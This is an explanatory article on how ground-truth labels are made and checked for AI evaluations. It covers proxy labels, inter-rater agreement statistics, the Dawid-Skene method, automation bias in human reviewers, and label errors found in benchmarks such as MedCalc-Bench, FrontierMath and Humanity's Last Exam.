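# Ground truth, audits and the correctness of AI outputs

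## What makes an AI output correct, and what is a ground-truth label?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write summaries, read medical scans, score loan applications and produce computer code. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems often describe their quality with a single percentage, such as "right 93% of the time". To get that figure, someone compared some of the system's outputs (an output is one answer, document, decision or piece of code) with what they took to be the right answers, and counted the matches.

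Machine learning researchers usually call the right answers "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the expression to remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for measurements made at ground level, as opposed to readings of data collected from a distance. Many computer scientists now apply the term to any dataset of recorded answers, and *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a usage in which ground truth is whatever the labellers label. Under that definition, nobody can say that the ground truth contains a mistake.

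Two words keep the matter straight. The ground truth is the set of facts that decide whether an output is correct, whether or not anyone has written them down. A label is a recorded judgement, either of what the right answer is or of whether a given output is correct, and a label can be wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, build this distinction into their notation. They studied MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an answer key) that asks language models to work out medical risk scores from patient notes. For each question they write $y^*$ for the answer a conscientious physician would give and $\hat{y}$ for the benchmark's label, which they treat as an estimate of $y^*$. With $o$ for the model's output, and leaving aside the small margin of error that the benchmark allows, two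 different percentages appear:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_i = \hat{y}_i] \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_i = y^*_i]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Benchmarks report the first quantity, but readers generally want the second. When a label is wrong, a correct output lowers the score and an output that repeats the label's mistake raises it.

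An invented case makes this easier to follow. An insurer has an AI system that summarises claims. The system has written 10,000 summaries and marked 9,000 of them high confidence and 1,000 low confidence. The insurer draws 400 at random from the whole batch, and experienced claims handlers compare each one with its file. They accept 372 as correct and reject 28, which gives 93%. A check of this sort is an audit: people or tools examine a chosen set of outputs, or a benchmark's labels. (It has nothing to do with auditing a company's accounts.)

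Somebody has to decide what "correct" means before the handlers start, because the file alone doesn't determine it. A summary that gives the right date, parties and amount but leaves out an earlier leak under the same sink could be marked correct or incorrect, and the choice can change the final percentage considerably. Högberg and her co-authors describe researchers who trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The researchers then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, trained a new model, and got 92%. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for.

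Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. They are surely right about categories and labels, but once the insurer has fixed its rule, there is usually a fact that nobody constructs, such as whether the file records a payment of 4,200. How often that holds depends on the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) suggests that it is reasonable to assume a single shared answer for recognising digits or objects, whereas people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may each have a coherent reading.

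### Where labels come from

Labels that come from a definition or a calculation ought to be the most reliable. For example, two people who apply the same published risk formula to the same patient's data should get the same score. MedCalc-Bench covers 55 medical calculators of this kind, but errors entered its labels at every stage of production. One language model matched notes to questions, another (GPT-4) extracted the patients' data, and scripts did the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues found a physiologically impossible albumin value, perhaps because GPT-4 had confused albumin with haemoglobin. They also found a script that counted one item of a coma scale twice, and a question that required a high-blood-sugar correction for a patient whose blood sugar was low, so it had no correct answer. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

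*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports a misspelt variable name, "liver_diease", that silently removed the liver points from one index for every patient with liver disease. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied heavily on AI models, which is a reason for some caution, but anyone can check the misspelling in the public code. Formulas also change. The standard equation for kidney function has a 2009 and a 2021 version, so a model can apply one correctly and be marked wrong because the answer key uses the other.

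Even with physical measurements, someone has to turn the reading into a label. Researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before the impact and one from after. Högberg and colleagues point out that some new craters were probably labelled "not fresh" only because no earlier image existed. They also cite a case in which undocumented processing after measurement had made a set of open MRI scans easier than real ones, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

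When no instrument gives the answer, people rely on expert judgement. Radiologists, for example, mark whether scans show a tumour, but they disagree with one another, and the same radiologist sometimes reads a scan differently the second time. Even the $y^*$ in the MedCalc-Bench study is an expert label, from one physician per case, and Ye and colleagues concede that physicians miscalculate too.

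A less obvious error arises when someone simplifies the experts' answers. A much-used dataset of mushrooms, drawn from a field guide, has two classes, edible and poisonous. Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which they were. That rule is sensible for deciding what to eat, but it turns "nobody knows" into "poisonous", and later users of the dataset can't undo it. For tasks that need no expert, researchers hire crowds. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. A picture was included if enough of them agreed, and that agreement is the only evidence for its label.

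Sometimes one can check a prediction by waiting for the outcome. A bank predicts that a borrower will repay, and a few years later the borrower has repaid or defaulted. But the decision made in the meantime may have changed the outcome. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, mention patients who enter a treatment programme, which can raise their medical costs while it improves their health. The decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. If the bank turns down an applicant, it can't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

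Finally, a machine can check the output. Programmers test code by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900, so the label "passes" holds only for the cases tested. Tests can also reject a working program, for example because it prints the date in an unexpected format. A formal proof, in which a computer verifies that a program meets a written specification, covers every input, but the specification may not capture what people wanted.

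### Two ways for an audit to be wrong

The claims handlers' 400 verdicts are expert labels, so some of them may be mistaken. Suppose that a reader with unlimited time and perfect knowledge went over the same 400 summaries and found 360 really correct. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Really correct | Really incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers accept | 356 | 16 | 372 |
| Handlers reject | 4 | 24 | 28 |
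| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The AI system's accuracy is 360 out of 400, or 90%, although the audit reported 93%. The handlers gave the right verdict on 356 + 24 = 380 of the 400 summaries, so their accuracy is 95%. Their sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that they accept, 356 out of 360, or about 99%. Their false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that they accept, 16 out of 40, or 40%. The base rate is the share of correct outputs among all those they judged, which is the same as the system's accuracy, 90%.

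So handlers can be right 95% of the time and still miss four errors in ten, because errors are rare. A handler who accepted every summary unread would be right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%, so an auditor's accuracy means little without the sensitivity and false-positive rate. The handlers' mistakes also explain the gap between 93% and 90%. They accepted 16 bad summaries and rejected only 4 good ones, a surplus of 12 in 400.

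Medical researchers have long used this scheme. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes how they compare an index test with a reference standard for a target condition, which correspond to output, label and fact. The word "positive" can confuse readers who know the medical terms. In medicine, a positive result usually means that the disease is present, so a sensitive test detects most cases of the disease. In an audit of AI outputs, "positive" means accepted as correct, so an audit that detects most incorrect outputs has a low false-positive rate.

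### Right label, wrong question

Suppose the insurer skips the audit and counts a summary as correct whenever the handler who used it made no changes. The computer records every change, so these labels show exactly which summaries were edited, but busy handlers leave errors uncorrected. These are proxy labels, which record something easy to observe in place of what the insurer wants to know. Guerdan and colleagues list several in common use: cost of care as a proxy for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

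The best-studied proxy is re-arrest. US judges deciding whether to release a defendant want to know whether that person will commit another crime. Nobody observes all crimes, so risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS predict a new arrest instead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the resulting distortion on the people who chose this proxy.

The gap between arrests and offences can be partly measured. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) analysed violent incidents with one offender and one victim that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Averaged over the states, 73% of murders, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes led to an arrest. For simple assault, the rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, so the same offence was about half as likely to lead to an arrest in Memphis.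 These rates probably overstate how often offences lead to arrest, because they omit crimes that nobody reported. Some people are also arrested for offences they did not commit.

There is no obvious simple correction, because the racial disparity in arrests appears to differ by offence. In these data, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues note, earlier research suggests that minorities are at higher risk of arrest.

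A proxy can make a worse model look better. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for this person but wrongly suggest that they commit more crime.

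Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the information the model already has and $Z$ a further item, and suppose the prediction depends linearly on $Z$. If, among people with the same $X$, $Z$ correlates positively with $Y'$ and negatively with $Y$ (or the reverse), adding $Z$ cannot improve the prediction of $Y$ and will generally worsen it, while the fit to $Y'$ improves. It is less clear whether the condition holds for real offenders. The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests, but they had to simulate the offending because no one has data on it.

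Benchmarks for language models have a similar weakness, because people often want to know about an ability such as "reasoning", which nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark makers attend to whether their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts recorded what each paper claimed to measure, along with its tasks, scoring and conclusions. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those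 definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

They consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning. The answer key can be entirely correct whichever way the scores are interpreted.

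The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its percentages also depend on expert labels. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad findings probably still hold, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

Even if the insurer has asked the right question, the reliability of its 93% figure depends on three other conditions. First, the labels must be right, meaning that the handlers accepted and rejected the summaries they should have. Second, the 400 checked summaries must represent the 9,600 that nobody opened, including the low-confidence ones. Third, it must be possible to determine the right answer, which is doubtful when a summary depends on an engineer's report that no handler can follow, or when the evidence was thrown away with the ruined carpet.

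## How reliable are the people who label and audit?

The insurer's 93% is only as good as the handlers' verdicts. A cheap way to test those is to give two handlers the same 100 summaries and keep them from conferring. Suppose this happens (the figures are again invented):

| | Handler B accepts | Handler B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A accepts | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Handler A rejects | 4 | 4 | 8 |
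| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The handlers agree on 92 summaries, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each handler accepts 92% of the summaries they see, and two people who accepted 92% at random would agree on about 85%. They would both accept 84.6% (0.92 × 0.92) and both reject 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

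$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.8528}{1 - 0.8528} \approx 0.46$$

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts, so these handlers get a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Their kappa is this low because, as the table shows, both handlers rejected only 4 of the 12 summaries that at least one of them rejected. The 88 summaries they both accepted make their overall agreement look high, but an audit is meant to find bad summaries, and they rarely agree on which ones are bad.

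Kappa is hard to interpret on its own, though, because it depends on the base rate. If half the batch had been bad, and the handlers had agreed on accepting 46, agreed on rejecting 46 and split on 8 as before, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. Some statisticians regard this dependence as a defect. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the handlers in the table. It seems safest to publish the table itself.

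The number of possible verdicts also affects how often two raters would agree by chance. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, compared his own verdicts on AI answers with those of an AI judge (an AI model that decides whether another model's output is correct). In one round they agreed on only 18 of 30 answers, or 60%. But with six verdicts to choose from, they would have agreed only about 27% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.45, almost the same as for the insurer's handlers.

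Cohen's version of kappa needs exactly two people who judge all the same items. Real audits are messier: a dozen handlers might share the 400 summaries, with three people reading some and two reading others. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of people and with missing verdicts. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if someone shuffled the same verdicts at random among the summaries:

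$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight. If handlers grade the seriousness of each error from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 can count for much less than a 1 against a 5, whereas basic kappa counts both equally. For the two handlers above, who only accept or reject, alpha is also about 0.46.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. If every summary is either correct or incorrect, exactly one handler is wrong each time they disagree. At least 8 of their 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 96%. The table gives no useful minimum for accuracy, because both handlers may be wrong when they agree.

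People who check AI outputs can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control where the errors were. One figure was right, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Two participants picked at random would agree about that figure roughly two times in three, usually on the wrong answer.

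### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With three or more handlers, the insurer can do better than counting how often they agree. It can use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right answers and each handler's error rates together.

Their model assumes that each summary has a true status, correct or incorrect, which nobody has observed. A share $p$ of the summaries are correct. Each handler $j$ has an error table. With two verdicts, the handler's sensitivity $s_j$ and false-positive rate $f_j$ determine the whole table. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if handler $j$ accepts summary $i$ and 0 otherwise. The method runs as follows.

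1. Make a first guess at $q_i$, the probability that summary $i$ is correct. The share of handlers who accepted it will do.
2. Use these guesses as weights to estimate the error tables and the overall share of correct summaries:

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i a_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i} \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\, a_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-q_i)} \qquad p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i$$

3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability for each summary:

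$$q_i = \frac{p \prod_j s_j^{a_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-a_{ij}}}{p \prod_j s_j^{a_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-a_{ij}} + (1-p)\prod_j f_j^{a_{ij}}(1-f_j)^{1-a_{ij}}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimates settle with 90% of summaries correct. Handlers A and B each accept 99% of correct summaries and 40% of incorrect ones. Handler C accepts 99% of correct summaries and 10% of incorrect ones. If A and B accept a summary that C rejects, the weight for "correct" is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0088, and the weight for "incorrect" is 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.0144. The probability that the summary is correct is therefore about 38%, even though the majority accepted it. C's rejection outweighs the two acceptances because C seldom rejects a correct summary, and A and B often accept incorrect ones.

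Two handlers are not enough, because their table contains only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns (the share of correct summaries and two error rates for each handler). Even with three handlers, the model fits the data equally well if "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped, so the method relies on most handlers doing better than guessing.

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the handlers' errors are independent: among incorrect summaries, B must be no more likely to miss an error when A has missed it. If B copies A, B's acceptance adds no information, and the correct probability in the example is 20%, not 38%. The method also could not detect the copying. Two handlers who never disagree can fit the model only if neither ever errs, so the method would estimate that A and B never err and count every disagreement with them as C's mistake.

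People can make the same errors without copying each other. They may share a gap in their training, as with the electricity figures, where more participants would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. They may also have seen the same AI suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled unaided, and warn that agreement can then overstate the quality of the labels.

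### Slips, missing knowledge and real disagreement

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one true label. Two people may disagree because one of them was careless or doesn't know enough, or because they both understood the item but judge it differently. These causes call for different remedies.

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect decide whether each comment was sexist. To detect carelessness, they hid 450 clear-cut comments among the rest. The annotators got 98.3% of these right on average, and the least accurate annotator got 95.3%. The researchers also showed annotators 96 comments again in a later batch, and on average the annotators repeated their first answer for 93.4% of them.

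To make sure the annotators knew enough, Bazaid and Zubiaga required them to be nationals of the country in question who were born there and lived there. A first pilot had required only residence, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of these participants turned out to have a different nationality.

After all this, the annotators still split on 34.1% of the comments. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.53. Two annotators drawn at random agreed on about 77% of comments, compared with 51% expected by chance. Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement. If the inconsistent answers to repeated comments were random slips, each annotator would slip on roughly 3 comments in 100, which would split a group of three on about 10% of comments.

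Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because annotators have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist and another 55%, though both did well on the clear-cut comments. Two of the three Saudi annotators applied the label to a comment stating that a wife's duty is obedience and raising the children. It's hard to see what further fact would settle their disagreement with the third.

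Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge that the clear-cut comments don't show how annotators label borderline ones. The annotators answered only yes or no, so nobody knows what they disagreed about in any particular comment. The three annotators, aged 20 to 31, also can't represent a country's population.

Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can also look like real disagreement. In Mohammadi's first round, he and the AI judge agreed on 28 of 30 verdicts. Both disagreements were over correct answers that added an unsupported claim, a case his instructions did not mention. If the insurer's handlers disagree about summaries that omit the earlier leak under the sink, the insurer should probably rewrite its rule before blaming the handlers.

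### One label or several?

Most dataset makers settle disagreements by majority vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, five people labelled each quotation, and a label became part of the ground truth if three of them chose it.

There is a good case for majority voting. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, so someone has to turn the votes into a decision. Voting also removes isolated mistakes. And where there is a plain fact, minority answers have no special value. If the file records a payment of 4,200, there is no reason to keep an answer of 4,300.

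A majority label doesn't show whether the annotators voted two to one or unanimously, and it counts a model that agrees with the third annotator as wrong. The models that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined most closely differed from the label on 30–45% of the contested comments, where the vote was split, but on only 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator would also differ from the majority on a third of the contested comments, so a good part of the models' measured error on them reflects the annotators' own disagreement.

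Scoring against the full spread of votes instead of the majority label can change which system looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexist tweets in which the organisers scored entries both ways. The team that came first by majority label came 14th to 16th against the full spread of votes.

Training on all the annotators' votes, rather than only the majority label, has brought limited benefits. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on the majority label, on the share of annotators who labelled a comment "sexist", and on each annotator's labels separately. The three methods predicted the majority label about equally well. Training on vote shares generally brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. No method reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about.

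The stronger argument for keeping individual votes is that it takes almost no extra effort and lets people decide later whether to compute a majority. Nobody can recover the votes from the majority alone, just as nobody can now separate the poisonous mushrooms from those of unknown edibility.

### Experts who revise their answers

Voting and the Dawid-Skene method both need several competent people to label each item, and for specialised work there may be only one. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had this problem with "deep research reports", long documents in which an AI system draws together many scientific sources. In their trials of the task, even a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slow and unreliable on a neighbouring branch. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without improving the labels.

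Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy directly in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The student then judged whether the scientific literature supported about 40 claims sampled from each report.

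About a quarter of the claims were tests whose answers the researchers knew. Some were true statements with a clear source. Most were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error, for example by swapping the findings of two papers. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims were the tests.

Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the test claims right. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained planted errors, so somebody who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. The 60.8% mainly reflects how often the experts missed planted errors, and their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims might be quite different. Of the claims without planted errors, the experts eventually judged 27% unsupported. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time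 AI saves, cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better at detection than they are.

Huang and colleagues then used a method they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checked the same claims and had to supply a verdict, with evidence and reasons, wherever it disagreed with the expert's label. The expert compared this with the existing label and its justification, and changed the label if the agent had the better case. The researchers scored the agent against the labels only after these revisions. Over three such rounds, each with a stronger agent, the experts' accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

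The first of these rounds shows how the gain came about. When the percentages are converted into counts, the experts corrected their answers on 32 of the 143 test claims after a correct agent challenged them. On another 23 claims, the expert was right and the agent was wrong, and the expert wrongly deferred to the agent on 4 of them. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of these. This last result follows largely from the design, since only disagreements go back to the expert, so any mistake the expert and the agent share stays in the answer key.

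The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the agents, because the same experts returned to the same claims and no comparison group rechecked them without AI. The extra time was modest, however. The original labelling took 65.5% of the experts' hours, and the three rounds of revision took the rest.

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the research group's plain-language account, explains its title by the difference between labelling and auditing. An expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can compare two cases that are already in front of them. The account argues that if a stronger system can keep exposing mistakes in the labels, no version of the labels is final, and a score is meaningful only together with the version used to calculate it.

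This is persuasive about labels, which the group calls ground truth. Most of the facts, such as whether a paper reported a finding, didn't change between rounds. The procedure also creates a conflict of interest. The group's own checking system was the challenger in the last two rounds, so it helped to write the answer key later used to score it. It scored 83.4%, and the best competitor scored 69.1%. Huang and colleagues recognise that a benchmark can drift towards the typical verdicts of the systems used to revise it, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

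Mohammadi's pilot suggests that disagreements are worth this kind of second look even in a small audit. In the round where he and the AI judge agreed on 18 of 30 verdicts, he reviewed the other 12 and concluded that five were his own errors, three were clear mistakes by the judge, and four were borderline. If he had used his own labels as the answer key, all 12 would have counted against the judge. The exact split doesn't mean much, because he wrote the rules, did all the labelling and decided who had been wrong. He also didn't check the 18 agreements for errors.

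### Seeing the AI's answer first

Audit-then-score works because experts often recognise a better answer when they see one. But a person who has seen an AI system's answer can also stop looking for another. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. It matters for audits because a handler who checks a summary against its file normally starts with the AI's version in mind.

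The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI product did not exist. The experimenters made the wrong suggestions misleading on purpose, and a hospital might not tolerate such a high error rate.

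*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first on their own and then after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that was on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 29 others, correct advice led them to correct a mistaken estimate. The advice was right in many of the 560 assessments, so the rate must have been higher than 7% among cases where the first estimate was correct and the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, though the researchers had too little data to test this formally.

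The pathologists, who recorded their own judgement first, gave way less dramatically than the radiologists. Recording a judgement first may give some protection, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

Beck and colleagues can't settle it either, because all their participants saw a suggestion. Participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as an emission. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, and neither did the quality of the first three suggestions.

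One of the study's results is less alarming than its abstract suggests. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them reject fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. In an audit meant to find errors, though, the missed errors may matter more than overall accuracy.

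Reviewers may check less carefully when they believe errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer on AI drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the mistake whenever it consulted the relevant line. Because the reviewer was an AI model whose instructions included the drawbacks of checking, the experiment is at best weak evidence about people.

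Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker under realistic conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or experts on unfamiliar tasks. The four that did not find bias all had experts do work like their own, and the studies that did find it in such settings found much weaker evidence. The radiologists are an exception. AI suggestions can also help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases considerably better after seeing a language model's list of possibilities, although biased answers removed much of the gain. Specialists did not improve.

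The insurer's handlers are experts at their own job, so they are probably more reliable than online workers. Even so, the insurer could take some simple precautions. It could hide the "high confidence" mark from the handlers, since the mark implies that errors are rare. It could ask them to note the date, parties and amount from the file before they open the summary. It could also mix a few dozen summaries with known errors into the pile and count how many the handlers accept. That would give it a rough false-positive rate, which it could use to start correcting the 93%.

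## How many benchmark answers are wrong, and how are they found?

An insurer choosing between two AI systems may look at their benchmark scores before it pays anyone to read summaries. Benchmarks take little work to run because the answer key already exists. But people reuse the labels in that key for years, so one wrong label affects the score of every model they test. Some of the errors are easy to see. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, Allan brings 5 balloons to the park and Jake brings 6, and Jake then buys 3 more there. The question asks how many balloons Jake brought, and the answer in the key is 9 instead of 6. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives this problem as an example of the errors it identifies in fifteen benchmarks.

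In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten well-known test sets, using a method that flags examples whose labels conflict with a trained model's predictions. Guo notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) that the errors could change which model ranked highest. Gema and colleagues (2024) had people re-annotate questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to high-school mathematics, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in 6.49% of the questions, as cited by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026).

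### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

Before presenting FrontierMath in 2024, its makers commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but wanted a thorough human review first. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so 42% of version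 1's 350 problems had contained an error. Among the 50 hardest, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7.

Chance in drawing the subsample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. Even if the second reviewers had read only 20 problems, the probability of drawing at most one faulty problem would have been about 1 in 3,500. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since version 2 counts every problem that needed a correction and the early reviewers may have counted only serious faults. But according to the notice in May, a third of the problems had fatal errors. If that is right and the reviewers reported 1 in 20 problems, they noticed about one faulty problem in seven and accepted the rest, a false-positive rate of around 85%.

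The first reviews had the right design for estimating an error rate, but the reviewers could not recognise most of the errors. Epoch AI doesn't explain why. A reviewer who starts from the author's solution probably checks whether each step looks right, and can easily overlook a missing assumption that the author also overlooked. Few people can spend days solving a problem from scratch to check it. By 2026, AI models could attempt every problem, which gave the human reviewers a rival answer to compare with the author's. The experts in Huang and colleagues' experiment improved under similar conditions.

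Difficult benchmarks also collect errors because of how people build them. Makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, but a model also "fails" a question when the key is wrong. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all images that the models fail, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that they fail, then the share of wrong labels among the images kept is

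$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

In ImageNet, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Guo kept only the images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. These made up 3.8% of the images, and 61% of them had a wrong label. Guo therefore kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

These results are for images, and screening text questions may work differently. Human review can also remove some of the errors afterwards. For ImageNet-A, another benchmark built from a model's failures, human annotators selected clear pictures, and Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

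### Asking experts again

The most direct way to find errors is to pay for a second opinion on every question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 hard questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. According to jonathanpgabor's blog post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, more than 1,000 specialists helped develop it. Researchers at FutureHouse, a science laboratory, nevertheless concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

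*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the whole set in two stages. First, outside specialists judged the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, so reviewers could see where the models' answers differed sharply from the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found no fault in its wording or answer. That left 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to each question that looked fixable, and another expert chose between the versions or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid, and they recorded what kind of specialist might be able to.

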